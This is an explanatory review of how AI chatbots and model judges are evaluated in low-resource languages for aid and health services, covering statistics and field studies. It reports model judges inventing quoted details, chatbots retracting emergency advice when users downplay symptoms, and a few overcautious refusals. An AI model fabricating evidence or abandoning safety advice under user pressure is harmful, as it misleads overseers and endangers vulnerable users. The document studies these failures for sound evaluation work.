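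The explanations sometimes included made-up details. Glider criticised one answer for misrepresenting "Qadiran" as a "Mujtahid" (an authority on Islamic law), but neither word was in the answer. FlowJudge called another answer dangerous for suggesting that the user's symptoms were "medically obvious", but it hadn't suggested that. One guardrail treated a user as Syrian although the question gave no nationality. Inventions like these were more common when the policy or the answer was in Farsi, where a supervisor who reads only English is least able to notice them. A simple program could at least check whether the words a judge quotes appear in the answer.

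The guardrails' assessments also expressed confidence about facts the guardrails couldn't check. One scenario asked how many days an Iranian in Milan has to appeal after a rejected asylum claim. The models gave figures of around 15 and 30 days, and some of their English and Farsi answers conflicted. Someone who relies on the wrong figure could lose the right to appeal. FlowJudge, which had no access to a search engine or legal documents, still rated an answer "fully compliant" and described its information as factual.

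The study is small, and its only human rater was also an author, so we can't know whether another Farsi speaker would have agreed. FlowJudge and Glider ran only once, and Glider's scores might have changed quite a bit if it had been given the same policy again. The human baseline also has an unexplained inconsistency. A rating on Glider's 0-to-4 scale should be exactly one point below the same rating on FlowJudge's 1-to-5 scale, but the published averages are between 0.73 and 1.19 points lower. All the models are old by the standards of late 2026. The figure of 1.18 is good evidence that a judge can hide a gap between languages, but given these limits it isn't a reliable amount to subtract from another judge's Farsi scores.

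### How often do judges agree with people?

Most figures on how well language models judge answers in each language come from small checks within studies of other questions. Khullar and colleagues used a model to judge whether a triage model had understood a patient's message written in Latin letters. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) used one to label whether a model had refused a request. *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026) used Gemini 3 Flash to rate translations, and *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) used the older Gemini 2.0 Flash to score answers in Igbo, a Nigerian language.

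| What the judge assessed | Language | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of a message | Hindi | 95% |
| | Marathi, Punjabi | 90% |
| | Kannada | 85% |
| | Telugu | 80% |
| | Nepali | 75% |
| Refusal of a request | Telugu | 79% |
| | Four other Indian languages | Almost perfect |
| Quality of a translation | French, Indonesian | Correlation above 0.86 |
| | Khmer, Javanese, Ukrainian | Correlation of at least 0.73 |
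| Quality of the language | Igbo | Kappa 0.83 |
| Three other criteria, same answers | Igbo | Kappa 0.10 to 0.26 |

Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect agreement. The first group of percentages is imprecise because each is based on only 20 messages, so Hindi and Nepali differ by just four messages. The translation result is more encouraging because Gemini 3 Flash matched native speakers better than COMET or chrF++, whose correlations ranged from 0.27 to 0.62.

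The Igbo results depend far more on what the judge is asked to assess than on the language. The same judge could tell good Igbo from bad but gave credit for content that the human annotator thought was missing. On one criterion, the human's average score was 0.05 out of 2 and the judge's was 0.57. On another, the judge usually scored answers one point too high but put them in nearly the right order (a rank correlation of 0.88). Subtracting a point would fix much of that error, but this kind of adjustment wouldn't help where the judge also gets the order wrong.

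Language models agree moderately well with people on safety labels. *IndicSafe* (2026) compared GPT-4o's labels with those of 18 bilingual annotators on 3,000 responses and found an average kappa of 0.63 across languages. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), model judges deciding whether a model had agreed to write misinformation usually matched people more than 85% of the time, but did notably worse in Igbo.

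A language model's judgments can also be consistent but wrong. *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026) used a model to mark and categorise passages in AI-generated stories for five African communities. In Hausa, the model's repeated runs matched each other with an F1 of 0.82, but its exact match with the human annotations was 0.08. The human annotators also disagreed with each other, so not all of that gap is due to the model's errors.

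The best-known result on consistency between languages is also easy to misread, because kappa can be very low when nearly all the labels are the same. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, asked five models to judge the same correct answers in different languages, 25 in all, and found an average kappa of about 0.3. For maths answers in English and Telugu, Llama 3.3 had a kappa of 0.002. To see how kappa can be low when most labels match, suppose a judge accepts 95 of 100 correct answers in English and 95 of the same 100 in Telugu, and the labels match on 92. Chance alone would produce about 90.5 matches, so kappa is (92 − 90.5) / (100 − 90.5), or only 0.16. On one of Fu and Liu's tests, GPT-3.5 had a kappa of 0.14 but accepted 98% of the correct answers, so its labels were much more consistent than the kappa alone would lead a reader to think.

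### Are judges too generous in low-resource languages?

*Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) tested language-model judges on the same questions and answers in 23 languages, using professional translations. Average scores differed between languages by about half a point on a five-point scale. Hindi and Hebrew scored highest, and Italian, French and English were among the lowest. When Qwen3-32B judged safety, Farsi was among the three languages it scored most leniently, which fits the FlowJudge result.

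A half-point difference in score matters when an agency uses a fixed pass mark. One scoring model accepted 23% of safety responses in English and 67% of the same responses in Ukrainian. For the loaded question "Why does free speech lead to hate speech?", it scored a poor answer −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian, so the answer passed only in Ukrainian. The model still ranked a better answer above it in both languages, so tests in which a judge chooses between two answers won't reveal this problem.

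Zhou and colleagues found that models gave higher scores to text they were less certain about, although this explained only part of the difference between languages.

Other studies instead suggest that model judges can be too harsh in these languages. In *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026), GPT-5.2 mostly scored teaching material in ten African languages lower than native speakers did. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) found that on one test its judge accepted 14 percentage points fewer Hindi answers than people did. It found no difference in English, but the test had only about 50 answers per language. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) cites earlier work in which judges gave higher scores to high-resource languages.

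These results don't all conflict, since a judge can be more generous in Hindi than in English and still be stricter than a Hindi speaker. But they show that no single correction works for all low-resource languages, so an agency has to test whether its own judge scores too high or too low for its language and rubric.

### Which remedies work?

#### Changing the language or the rubric

An agency could translate each answer into English before judging it. Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026), in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, compared this with other methods on more than 12,000 machine translations involving African languages. The table shows how closely each judge's scores followed human ratings, as a rank correlation:

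| Method | Aya 32B | Gemma 27B | Qwen 32B | Qwen 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the judge to act as an evaluator for that language | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Give instructions in English | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Give instructions in the language being judged | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| Translate into English, then judge | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.25 |

Translating first did badly, but this was a hard test for it because the task was to judge translations, and another translation step can hide the errors the judge is looking for. Translating first might work better for judging a chatbot's advice, where the content matters more than the wording. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) found that judging in English gave similar results to judging the original in well-resourced languages, with slight differences in Zulu. But the study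 compared the two methods only with each other, so it doesn't show which was closer to what people thought.

Language models are good at comparing one English text with another. In *M-GATE*, three small models scored English sentences that had been translated into another language and back, and their average score correlated at 0.78 with that of three professional linguists. This doesn't show whether the text in the other language was good.

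Writing the rubric in the user's language helped Gemma but hurt Aya, so a prompt that works for one judge may fail for another. In a separate part of the study, where the judges scored human-written reference answers, this change lowered the average score Aya gave in Yoruba by 2.16 points. Native speakers had checked only some of the translated prompts, so poor translation may have contributed.

Pakzad and Nissani recommend adding examples of safe and unsafe answers in each language, though they haven't tested this. For instance, advice to contact one's embassy looks harmless under a general safety policy but could expose a political refugee to arrest. More detail isn't always better. When Fu and Liu gave GPT-4o a more specific rubric for reading questions, its consistency across languages fell from 0.32 to 0.22. Asking for an explanation helped slightly in all their comparisons.

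#### Adding judges or search

Fu and Liu also took a majority vote of three open-weight judges. On yes-or-no labels, the vote was more consistent across languages than the worst of the three judges in four out of five tests, but more consistent than the best in only two. Voting mainly protects against accidentally choosing a bad judge.

Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, show why agreement between judges is weak evidence. Five models and three people scored answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. These are the average correlations between pairs:

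| Criterion | Two people | Two judges | A judge and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the answer do what the user asked? | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Is the language acceptable? | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Does it contain invented information? | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.24 |

On the last two criteria, the model judges agreed with each other about as much as the human raters did, but they agreed much less with the human raters. The models' scores evidently reflected a shared standard of quality that the human raters didn't use.

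Mukherjee and colleagues correctly conclude that adding judges can't close this gap, but they are a little too pessimistic. On language, their results imply that one judge's ratings have a correlation of about 0.25 with the average of two human raters, compared with 0.38 for five judges combined and 0.43 for a third person. Using five judges therefore closes most of the gap between one judge and a third person. On whether the answer did what the user asked, five judges did better than one person.

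Two model judges can agree on a label that a native speaker would reject. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, the second judge, GPT-6 Luna, agreed almost perfectly with the main judge in every language. But the Telugu reviewer rejected 68 of the main judge's 320 labels, each time because the judge had wrongly labeled the answer a refusal. The errors were concentrated, with 46 of the 68 coming from four prompts, but comparing the two judges would not have revealed them.

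With search access, a judge model could check the appeal deadline against the current Italian rule. Pakzad and Nissani recommend search access, but their study did not compare guardrails with and without it. Search would also do little to help a judge model that misreads the Farsi answer.

#### Checking against native speakers

*BabelJudge* (2026) offers a first test that needs no human ratings. Software damages a good answer and then checks whether the judge prefers the original. It shows the judge the two answers in both orders, because judges can favour whichever comes first. A judge that fails is not worth using, but one that passes could still be far too generous, as Zhou and colleagues' Ukrainian example shows.

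Human ratings can also go into the judge's prompt as examples. Mukherjee and colleagues did this for health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam, using an Indian model they had already trained on human ratings. The correlation between its ratings and people's reached 0.18, compared with 0.12 for GPT-5.5 without examples. Even 0.18 is far too low to rely on for health advice.

The most useful check is to have native speakers score a sample of real answers without seeing the judge's scores, then compare the two sets of scores separately for each language and criterion. Evaluators can also use a modest sample to correct the judge's average score statistically, even if individual scores remain wrong. Comparison with expert labels showed that an early version of the judge for an Indian maternal-health chatbot agreed with the experts only 68.3% of the time.

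## How much can a few expert judgements show?

A few dozen expert judgements can show that a system is failing badly in a language, but they can't show that dangerous errors are rare. Choosing carefully which messages the experts judge makes the judgements more useful. Scores from a model judge add little unless they closely match the experts' scores. Methods that use no expert judgements depend on assumptions that can easily fail in a crisis.

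### Error bars for small samples

Suppose a Somali-speaking nurse reviews 17 triage decisions and judges 15 of them (88%) correct. With a different 17 messages, the count might have been 13 or 17. The true rate is the share of decisions she would judge correct if she reviewed every message. A *95% confidence interval* is a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in 95% of repeated samples.

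The textbook interval is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed share and n is the number of messages. For 15 out of 17, it runs from 73% to an impossible 104%. For 17 out of 17, it runs from 100% to 100%, even though 17 good decisions don't prove that the system never fails.

The *Wilson interval* avoids both problems. It contains every possible true rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed share, with the standard error calculated from that possible rate instead of from p. With z = 1.96, its two ends are:

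(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

| Judged correct | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|
| 15 of 17 | 66% to 97% |
| 17 of 17 | 82% to 100% |
| 45 of 50 | 79% to 96% |
| 180 of 200 | 85% to 93% |
| 900 of 1,000 | 88% to 92% |

Halving the width of a confidence interval takes about four times as many judgements. Comparing two languages with the same precision takes even more. If experts accept 45 of 50 answers in one language and 40 of 50 in another, the gap is 10 percentage points, but its confidence interval runs from about −4 to +24.

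Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small tests with known true accuracy. Even with 100 questions, the textbook 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson interval did well at every size, as did a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all accuracies as equally likely. For a score of 15 out of 17, the Bayesian interval is 65% to 96%.

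All these intervals account only for chance in which messages were sampled. If the nurse overlooks errors, or if she reviewed only the messages that people complained about, the true rate could easily lie outside them.

### Failures that nobody has seen yet

Suppose that experts review 50 answers about medicines and find no dangerous ones. If the true rate of dangerous answers is p, the chance of seeing none in n random answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so 50 clean answers are compatible with a true rate of up to 6%. This is the *rule of three*. (Below about 30 answers, the exact limit is slightly lower than 3/n.)

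To show that fewer than one answer in 1,000 is dangerous, experts would have to review 3,000 answers without finding a dangerous one. At a minute per answer, that's 50 hours of work for each language.

### Choosing which messages to review

Imagine a chatbot that answers 10,000 Somali messages a month, of which 500 are about medicines, legal deadlines or emergencies. A random sample of 50 would include only two or three of these risky messages. *Stratified sampling* divides the messages into groups, or strata, and draws a random sample from each. The team could review 25 from each group:

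| | Messages | Reviewed | Correct | Messages each review stands for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 500 | 25 | 15 (60%) | 20 |
| Routine | 9,500 | 25 | 23 (92%) | 380 |

The raw total of 38 out of 50, or 76%, is too low for the whole service because risky messages make up half the sample but only 5% of all messages. Weighting each group by its share of all messages gives 0.05 × 60% + 0.95 × 92%, or about 90%. The variance is the sum over the groups of W²p(1 − p)/n, where W is the group's share of all messages, p is its rate in the sample and n is its sample size. The margin of error is about 10 points.

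Oversampling the risky messages made the overall figure slightly less precise, since a simple random sample of 50 would have had a margin of about 8 points. But it showed the team that accuracy on risky messages is between 41% and 77%, which is probably what the team most needed to know.

Someone has to sort the messages first, perhaps with a list of keywords. The sorting doesn't need to be perfect. A risky message that the keywords miss can still be sampled from the routine group, so the weighted estimate remains unbiased. Languages should be strata too, because if 2% of the traffic is in Tigrinya, a random sample of 200 messages will include only about four Tigrinya messages.

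Evaluators can also group messages by how likely the system is to get them wrong. Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, found that this could be ten times as efficient as simple random sampling. They used image datasets and had accurate predictions of where the models would fail. Such predictions are harder to get for a low-resource language.

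### One question in three languages

A team that asks a chatbot the same 60 questions in Amharic, Oromo and Somali gets 180 answers, but not 180 independent observations. The chatbot is likely to fail a question about an obscure asylum rule in all three languages, and an easy question will raise all three scores. Statisticians call such a group of related answers a *cluster*.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured the effect on MGSM, which has 250 school maths questions, each in ten languages. For Anthropic's models, the standard error was 0.86 points if all 2,500 answers were treated as independent, but 1.62 points if answers to the same question were treated as a cluster. The 2,500 answers therefore gave only as much precision as about 700 independent ones. If answers in the team's test were as strongly correlated as those in MGSM, its 180 answers would give as much precision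 as about 115 independent ones.

Several messages from one family also form a cluster, as do repeated runs of one question. The Python library *evalci* (2026) handles clusters, but the usual adjustment needs a fair number of them. Bowyer and colleagues found that this adjustment still gave intervals that were too narrow in small tests, and that only a Bayesian model with a separate difficulty for each cluster gave reliable ones.

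Asking the same questions in every language does help with comparing languages, because differences in difficulty largely cancel out. If the scores in two languages have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the difference is half what it would be with separate questions. (Miller's worked example of comparing two models gives a reduction of only a third, but the formula in the same paper gives a half.)

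### Adding a model judge's scores

Prediction-powered inference uses a few expert labels to correct a model judge's average score. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) developed it for many kinds of statistics in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. For a simple average, it is the same as what survey statisticians call the difference estimator.

Let f be the judge's score for an answer (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail) and Y the experts' score. The judge scores N answers that the experts haven't seen and n answers that they have. Then:

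- Estimate = average of f over the N answers − average of (f − Y) over the n answers
- Variance = σ²(f − Y)/n + σ²(f)/N

Here σ² means the variance of the quantity in brackets. Suppose the judge passes 90% of 2,000 answers, and that the results on another 100 answers, which experts also label, are:

| | Experts pass | Experts fail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 78 | 12 |
| Judge fails | 2 | 8 |

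The judge passes 90 of these 100 answers and the experts pass 80, so the judge's pass rate is 10 percentage points too high. Subtracting 10 points from the judge's 90% gives a corrected estimate of 80%.

The difference f − Y is +1 for 12 answers, −1 for 2 and 0 for the rest, so its variance is 0.14 − 0.10², or 0.13. The variance of the estimate is 0.13/100 + 0.09/2,000, or 0.001345. The margin is 1.96 times the square root of that, or 7.2 points.

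The expert labels alone also give 80%, with a margin of 7.8 points. Adding all 2,000 machine scores improves the precision only as much as about 19 extra expert labels would.

Without the correction, the team would have reported 90% with a margin of 1.3 points, which is wrong but looks much more precise. This kind of error can occur even when the judge seems to match the experts well. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, found that with many common measures of agreement on numeric scores, raw judge scores were most likely to produce a false finding when agreement was "almost perfect".

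#### How good must the judge be?

The original method can do worse than the expert labels alone when the judge is poor. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) fixes this by multiplying the judge's contribution by a weight that shrinks towards zero as the judge gets worse. In the example, the best weight is about 0.63 and reduces the margin to 6.8 points.

The next table again assumes 100 expert labels and 2,000 machine scores, but now the judge and the experts both pass 80% of answers, so they disagree equally often in each direction. The expert labels alone would give a margin of 7.8 points.

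| Disagreements in 100 answers | Margin, original method | Margin, weighted method |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| 8 | 5.8 | 5.3 |
| 16 | 8.0 | 6.8 |
| 24 | 9.8 | 7.6 |

With two disagreements, 100 expert labels are worth more than 500. With 16, the original method is already slightly worse than ignoring the judge.

Whether a judge is worth using depends on the squared correlation between its scores and the experts'. Arawjo's rule of thumb is that a judge is worth using when this is at least 0.4 and too poor to use when it is below 0.2. In the first example, the judge agreed with the experts on 86 of 100 answers, but the squared correlation was only 0.25 because most answers were good and the judge missed most of the bad ones.

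Few machine judges in low-resource languages are likely to reach a correlation of 0.4 with human ratings. *Exploring the Multilingual NLG Evaluation Abilities of LLM-Based Evaluators* (2025) reports weaker correlations in low-resource languages for all the models it tested, though those models are now old. Mukherjee and colleagues found correlations of 0.42 and 0.24 between machine judges and people in Indian languages. At those levels, even unlimited machine scores would narrow the margin of error by only about 9% and 3%, respectively.

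The problem extends beyond these languages. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with 68% of about 55,000 human choices between chatbot answers. If each side won about half the time, 100 human labels combined with GPT-5.2's judgements would be as informative as at most about 116 human labels alone.

The method also requires the labelled answers to be a random sample from the same set as the unlabelled ones. According to *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), the judge's scores must be independent of the labelled data, so a team that uses some expert labels to improve the judge's prompt needs new labels for the correction. If the team chooses which answers to label next based on earlier results, it needs a newer version of the method designed for that.

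#### Can a team reuse the correction?

Suppose an update to the chatbot lowers its true accuracy from 80% to 60%, and the judge makes mistakes at the same rates as before. The judge passed 78 of the 80 good answers (97.5%) and rejected 8 of the 20 bad ones (40%), so it will now pass 82.5% of all answers. Subtracting the old correction of 10 points gives 72.5%, which is 12.5 points too high.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that handles this case:

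Estimate = (share passed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of good answers that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of bad answers that it rejects. The formula gives (0.825 + 0.40 − 1) / (0.975 + 0.40 − 1), or 60%, which is correct. But the estimate is far less precise when the judge is weak. With the original 100 labels, its margin is about 14 points, nearly twice that of the expert labels alone.

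Lee and colleagues calculate that a judge equally accurate on good and bad answers must be right more than 85% of the time before this correction can beat a direct estimate from the same labels. If the chatbot's true accuracy is 80%, the judge must be right about 89% of the time. None of the seven judges they tested on human preferences between chatbots was good enough, although GPT-4.1 mini was good enough on an easier test.

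The correction also fails if the judge's error rates change. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measured judges by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0 for a useless judge and 1 for a perfect one. On biology questions, Mistral Large scored 0.38 when judging one model's answers and 0.09 when judging another's. Using one calibration for both models led to a confident conclusion that the better model was worse. A judge's error rates could differ just as much between languages, so expert labels in Amharic can't replace labels in Tigrinya.

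### Borrowing strength from related languages

A *hierarchical model* treats the accuracies in several languages as related and pulls each estimate towards the group average, most strongly for the languages with the fewest labels. This is like adding imaginary judgements to each language, with accuracy equal to the group average.

Suppose experts judge 50 answers in each of three languages and accept 90% of them, but accept only 5 of 10 in a fourth. If a statistical model that pools the languages gives the 90% average the weight of 20 extra judgements, its estimate for the fourth language is (5 + 18) / (10 + 20), or 77%. The 95% Wilson interval based on that language's ten labels alone runs from 24% to 76%. The pooled estimate could be right, since five errors in ten may be bad luck. But if the system really fails half the time in that language, pooling makes an alarming failure rate look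 acceptable.

*Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) uses a model of this kind to reduce the noise from a task with few questions. That makes sense for estimating an average over tasks, but an aid agency usually needs to find the language where the system performs worst, which may well have the fewest labels.

It is safer to pull a low-resource language's estimate towards those of languages with equally little data than towards that of a well-resourced relative, because *DEPART* (2026) found that scores rose with a language's level of digital resources in every model it tested. The statistical model normally estimates from the data how strongly to pull, but four languages provide very little information about how much languages vary. Anyone who reports a pooled estimate should therefore print the raw count beside it.

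### Estimating accuracy without any labels

Several methods estimate a classifier's accuracy on new messages without any new expert labels. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that this is impossible without assumptions about how the new messages differ from the old ones, and that no single method works for every kind of change. The main approaches each have a weak point:

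| Method | What it assumes | How a crisis could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Average the model's confidence | Answers given with 90% confidence are still right 90% of the time | The model is confidently wrong in a new dialect |
| Reweight old test messages to resemble the new ones | The same message still has the same correct label | "The bridge is closed" becomes urgent once it is the only way to the hospital |
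| Correct for a new mix of categories | Messages in each category look the same as before | Emergencies change from floods to cholera |
| Count disagreements between several models | The models make different mistakes | All of them learned the same wrong word for "fever" |

The second assumption is called *covariate shift* and the third is called *label shift*. *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels* (Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues, 2023) defines label shift as a change in how common each label is while the distribution of messages within each label stays the same.

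The two assumptions can lead to very different conclusions from the same data. Imagine a triage system that flags every message containing the word "water". In testing, 100 of 1,000 messages contain it, and 80 of those are urgent. Another 20 urgent messages don't contain it. After a flood, 500 of every 1,000 messages contain the word:

| | Covariate shift | Label shift |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent messages | 411 | 614 |
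| Urgent messages missed | 11 | 123 |
| Recall | 97% | 80% |

Under covariate shift, 80% of messages with the word are still urgent, and so are about 2% of the others. Under label shift, 80% of urgent messages still contain the word, so the jump to 500 means there are many more emergencies, including many reported in messages without the word. Collecting more unlabelled messages would describe the messages more exactly but couldn't show which rule connects them to the right labels. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) makes the same point for a related problem.

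An expert could start to tell which shift occurred by reading 50 of the messages without the word. About one of them should be urgent under covariate shift, and about 12 under label shift.

### A plan for 200 judgements in four languages

Suppose a chatbot for asylum seekers answers questions in Amharic, Oromo, Somali and Tigrinya, and the agency running it can afford 200 expert judgements. It could divide them like this:

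| | Per language | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to risky questions | 25 | 100 |
| Answers to routine questions | 15 | 60 |
| Second opinions on risky answers | 10 | 40 |

Each language gets the same number of questions, however much traffic it has, because the agency has to decide separately whether to offer the chatbot in each one. The team should draw the questions at random from real messages in each language, with no more than one from any person. The second reviewer shouldn't see the first reviewer's verdict.

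A second reviewer should judge ten of the answers in each language. With 50 judgements per language, this leaves 40 different answers instead of 50, which widens the margin of error only from about 11 to 12 points when accuracy is 80%. If the reviewers disagree on four of the ten shared answers, the difference in their standards is a bigger problem than the sample size. Where only one qualified reviewer exists, the agency can use the ten judgements to review more risky answers, and it should report that one person made all the decisions.

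The team can also agree beforehand to stop reviewing a language if at least five of its first ten risky answers are wrong. The true accuracy on risky questions would then be very unlikely to exceed 76%, and the remaining judgements would be more useful for retesting the chatbot after a fix.

For each language, the team should report the risky and routine results separately with Wilson intervals, and weight them by traffic if it needs an overall figure. A model judge can score the rest of the messages, but the plan shouldn't depend on it. With 40 labels, if the measured correlation between judge and expert is 0.5, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.7.

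This plan is good at catching common failures. If one risky answer in ten is dangerous, 25 answers have a 93% chance of including at least one. If the rate is one in 50, the chance is only 40%. If experts judge all 100 risky answers safe, the average rate of dangerous answers across the four languages is probably below 3%, but the rate in any one of them could be as high as 11%. Lowering that limit to 2% in a single language would take 150 risky answers without a dangerous one, or three-quarters of the budget.

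## How are systems evaluated while people are using them?

A careful team tests the system first on stored messages, then on live messages that staff still answer, and only then lets it reply to people directly. These methods are good at finding common errors. There is much less evidence on whether the systems make anyone healthier or safer, because the easiest things to count, such as messages, ratings and well-written notes, can improve while people's outcomes stay the same.

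The table lists the main methods, roughly from the least to the most risky for users:

| Method | What users experience | What it can detect | What it can't detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaying past messages | Nothing | Wrong answers to questions people really asked | How people would react to the answers |
| Silent running | Staff answer as usual, and the system's drafts stay hidden | Errors on current messages, slow replies, crashes | How people would react to the drafts |
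| Human approval of each reply | They get drafts that staff have checked | How often staff correct drafts, and why | Errors that staff overlook |
| Staged release | A small group gets replies directly | Common failures in real conversations | Rare harms |
| Review of sampled logs | Everyone gets replies directly, and experts read some of them later | Failures that are visible in the text | What people did next |
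| Randomised comparison | Chance decides who gets the system | Whether the system caused a difference | Rare harms, unless the trial is huge |

Replay and silent running mostly test the first reply in a conversation, because the user's second message responded to what a staff member wrote and may make no sense as a response to the AI's draft.

### MATRI before its release

*MATRI* (Jha, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a maternal-health chatbot for WhatsApp users in India. It answers questions in English, Hindi and Assamese, a language of the north-east. The chatbot first checks each message for danger signs by applying fixed rules and comparing the message with 22 descriptions of emergencies. If it finds any, it sends advice written by experts. Otherwise, it finds relevant passages in Indian health guidelines, and a language model writes an answer from them and labels its urgency. If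 the label indicates danger, the expert advice replaces or precedes the answer.

To test this, the project's partners wrote 150 patient profiles, and the team turned each one into a message in each language. In 45 of the profiles the patient needed emergency care, in another 45 she needed care the same day, and in 60 she needed neither. Jha and colleagues count all 90 patients who needed care as emergencies:

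| | English | Hindi | Assamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergencies caught (of 90) | 82 (91.1%) | 80 (88.9%) | 77 (85.6%) |
| Immediate emergencies missed (of 45) | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Immediate emergencies treated as same-day cases | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| Same-day cases missed (of 45) | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| False alarms (of 60) | 8 | 7 | 9 |

Overall, MATRI caught 239 of 270 emergencies, a recall of 88.5%. The gap between English and Assamese is only five cases, so it could be due to chance. The more serious problem is that the 88.5% counts an immediate emergency as caught even if the system only advised seeking care that day. Of the 135 immediate emergencies, 131 (97%) triggered some warning, but only 117 (87%) triggered the instruction to get emergency care now. (Precision was 90.9%, but it would be lower in real use, where far fewer than 60% of messages are emergencies.)

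The recall figure may not apply to the live service either. About 61% of the warnings in the test came from the check that runs after the language model has written its answer. The test used GPT-4 Turbo, but the live service launched with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Jha and colleagues don't report repeating the test with Gemini.

The team also replayed 781 real questions users had typed into an older, scripted version of the service. A model judge scored the answers from four versions of the system on a scale from 1 (best) to 3. Adding the danger check to the version that used guidelines improved the average correctness score from 1.57 to 1.39. The replay also revealed that the expert-written warnings existed only in English, so a woman who wrote in Assamese would have got her most urgent message in a language she might not read. This led the team to plan versions in local languages.

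Three maternal-health experts then checked the prepared replies that 17 real questions had triggered. They approved 15, including all four emergency warnings, and thought the other two were overcautious refusals. The experts reviewed at most a few dozen of the other 764 questions, so their check measures precision but not recall.

The experts also rated 59 ordinary answers, mainly to check the model judge. The judge agreed with the experts on correctness less (weighted kappa of 0.31) than the experts agreed with each other (0.45). An early version of the judge had marked answers down for admitting uncertainty and treated Indian guidelines as mistakes. Showing it the retrieved passages helped. Jha and colleagues don't report how many of the 59 answers the experts considered correct, which is probably what an agency would most want to know.

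### Simulated users

Simulated users can respond to a chatbot's answers and challenge them, which stored test questions can't do. *SIM-UT* (Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to play users of three real WhatsApp services: a hearing-health service in South Africa, a diabetes coach in Kenya and a screening service for a breathing programme in India. Each simulated user had a persona, such as a worker who can only eat in a canteen, and a scenario, such as a child with an ear infection who develops a stiff neck. Local staff had checked the personas against real conversations. Each simulated user exchanged up to ten messages with the chatbot, and a model judge scored the conversation.

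The simulation showed that the chatbots often recognised an emergency but withdrew their advice when the user played it down, a failure that testing with a single question would have missed. One simulated user in Kenya was 18 weeks pregnant and bleeding. After the chatbot told her to get urgent care, she asked whether the bleeding was fine if it came from sex and had stopped. The chatbot replied that light spotting was "usually not a problem". The Kenyan chatbot initially kept to its advice in only 2 of 9 scenarios like this, but did so in all 9 after several rounds of changes.

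Some of the failures came from the software around the model. A "thanks" from the user could end the session while an emergency was unresolved. In another case, a message about voices telling the user to harm her baby reached the main menu instead of a person. Rewriting the model's instructions wouldn't fix these faults, although in a transcript they look like the model's mistakes.

In the Indian service, the medical model MedGemma handled all the English conversations correctly but missed details in Hindi and mixed Hindi-English, such as *sirf ek hafte se* ("only for a week"). Those details could determine whether someone was eligible for the programme.

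Simulation shows that a failure can happen, but not how often it happens to real users. These tests don't measure how many pregnant women in Kenya play down bleeding, or how many go to hospital when the chatbot insists that they go. Claude also writes the simulated users' messages, so the tests cover only language that Claude can produce. If Claude's isiZulu is more standard than a real parent's, the chatbot will seem to understand isiZulu better than it does.

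The reported improvements should also be treated with some caution. In India, accuracy rose from 86% to 92% on the same 43 scenarios the team had used to find the faults, so it might be lower on new scenarios. In South Africa, the revised chatbot stopped reassuring a parent whose child might have meningitis, but it never recommended anything more urgent than visiting a clinic or pharmacy soon. The lead researchers also work for UserTrace, the company behind the simulator. Mittal and colleagues say that services still need live monitoring after release.

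### Silent running with a second opinion

Silent running is most informative when someone independently finds the right answer. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach with 660 patients at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. A community health worker examined each patient and wrote a care plan, then revised it after reading a language model's feedback. Neither plan affected the patient's treatment. A doctor separately examined and treated the same patient, and later rated both plans without knowing which one the AI had influenced.

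Academic doctors who read only the notes preferred the AI-assisted plans, but the doctors who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. Laboratory tests showed that the feedback led health workers to drop some unnecessary malaria tests, but also to add unnecessary tests for anaemia and urinary infections. The feedback didn't significantly increase the number of illnesses they detected.

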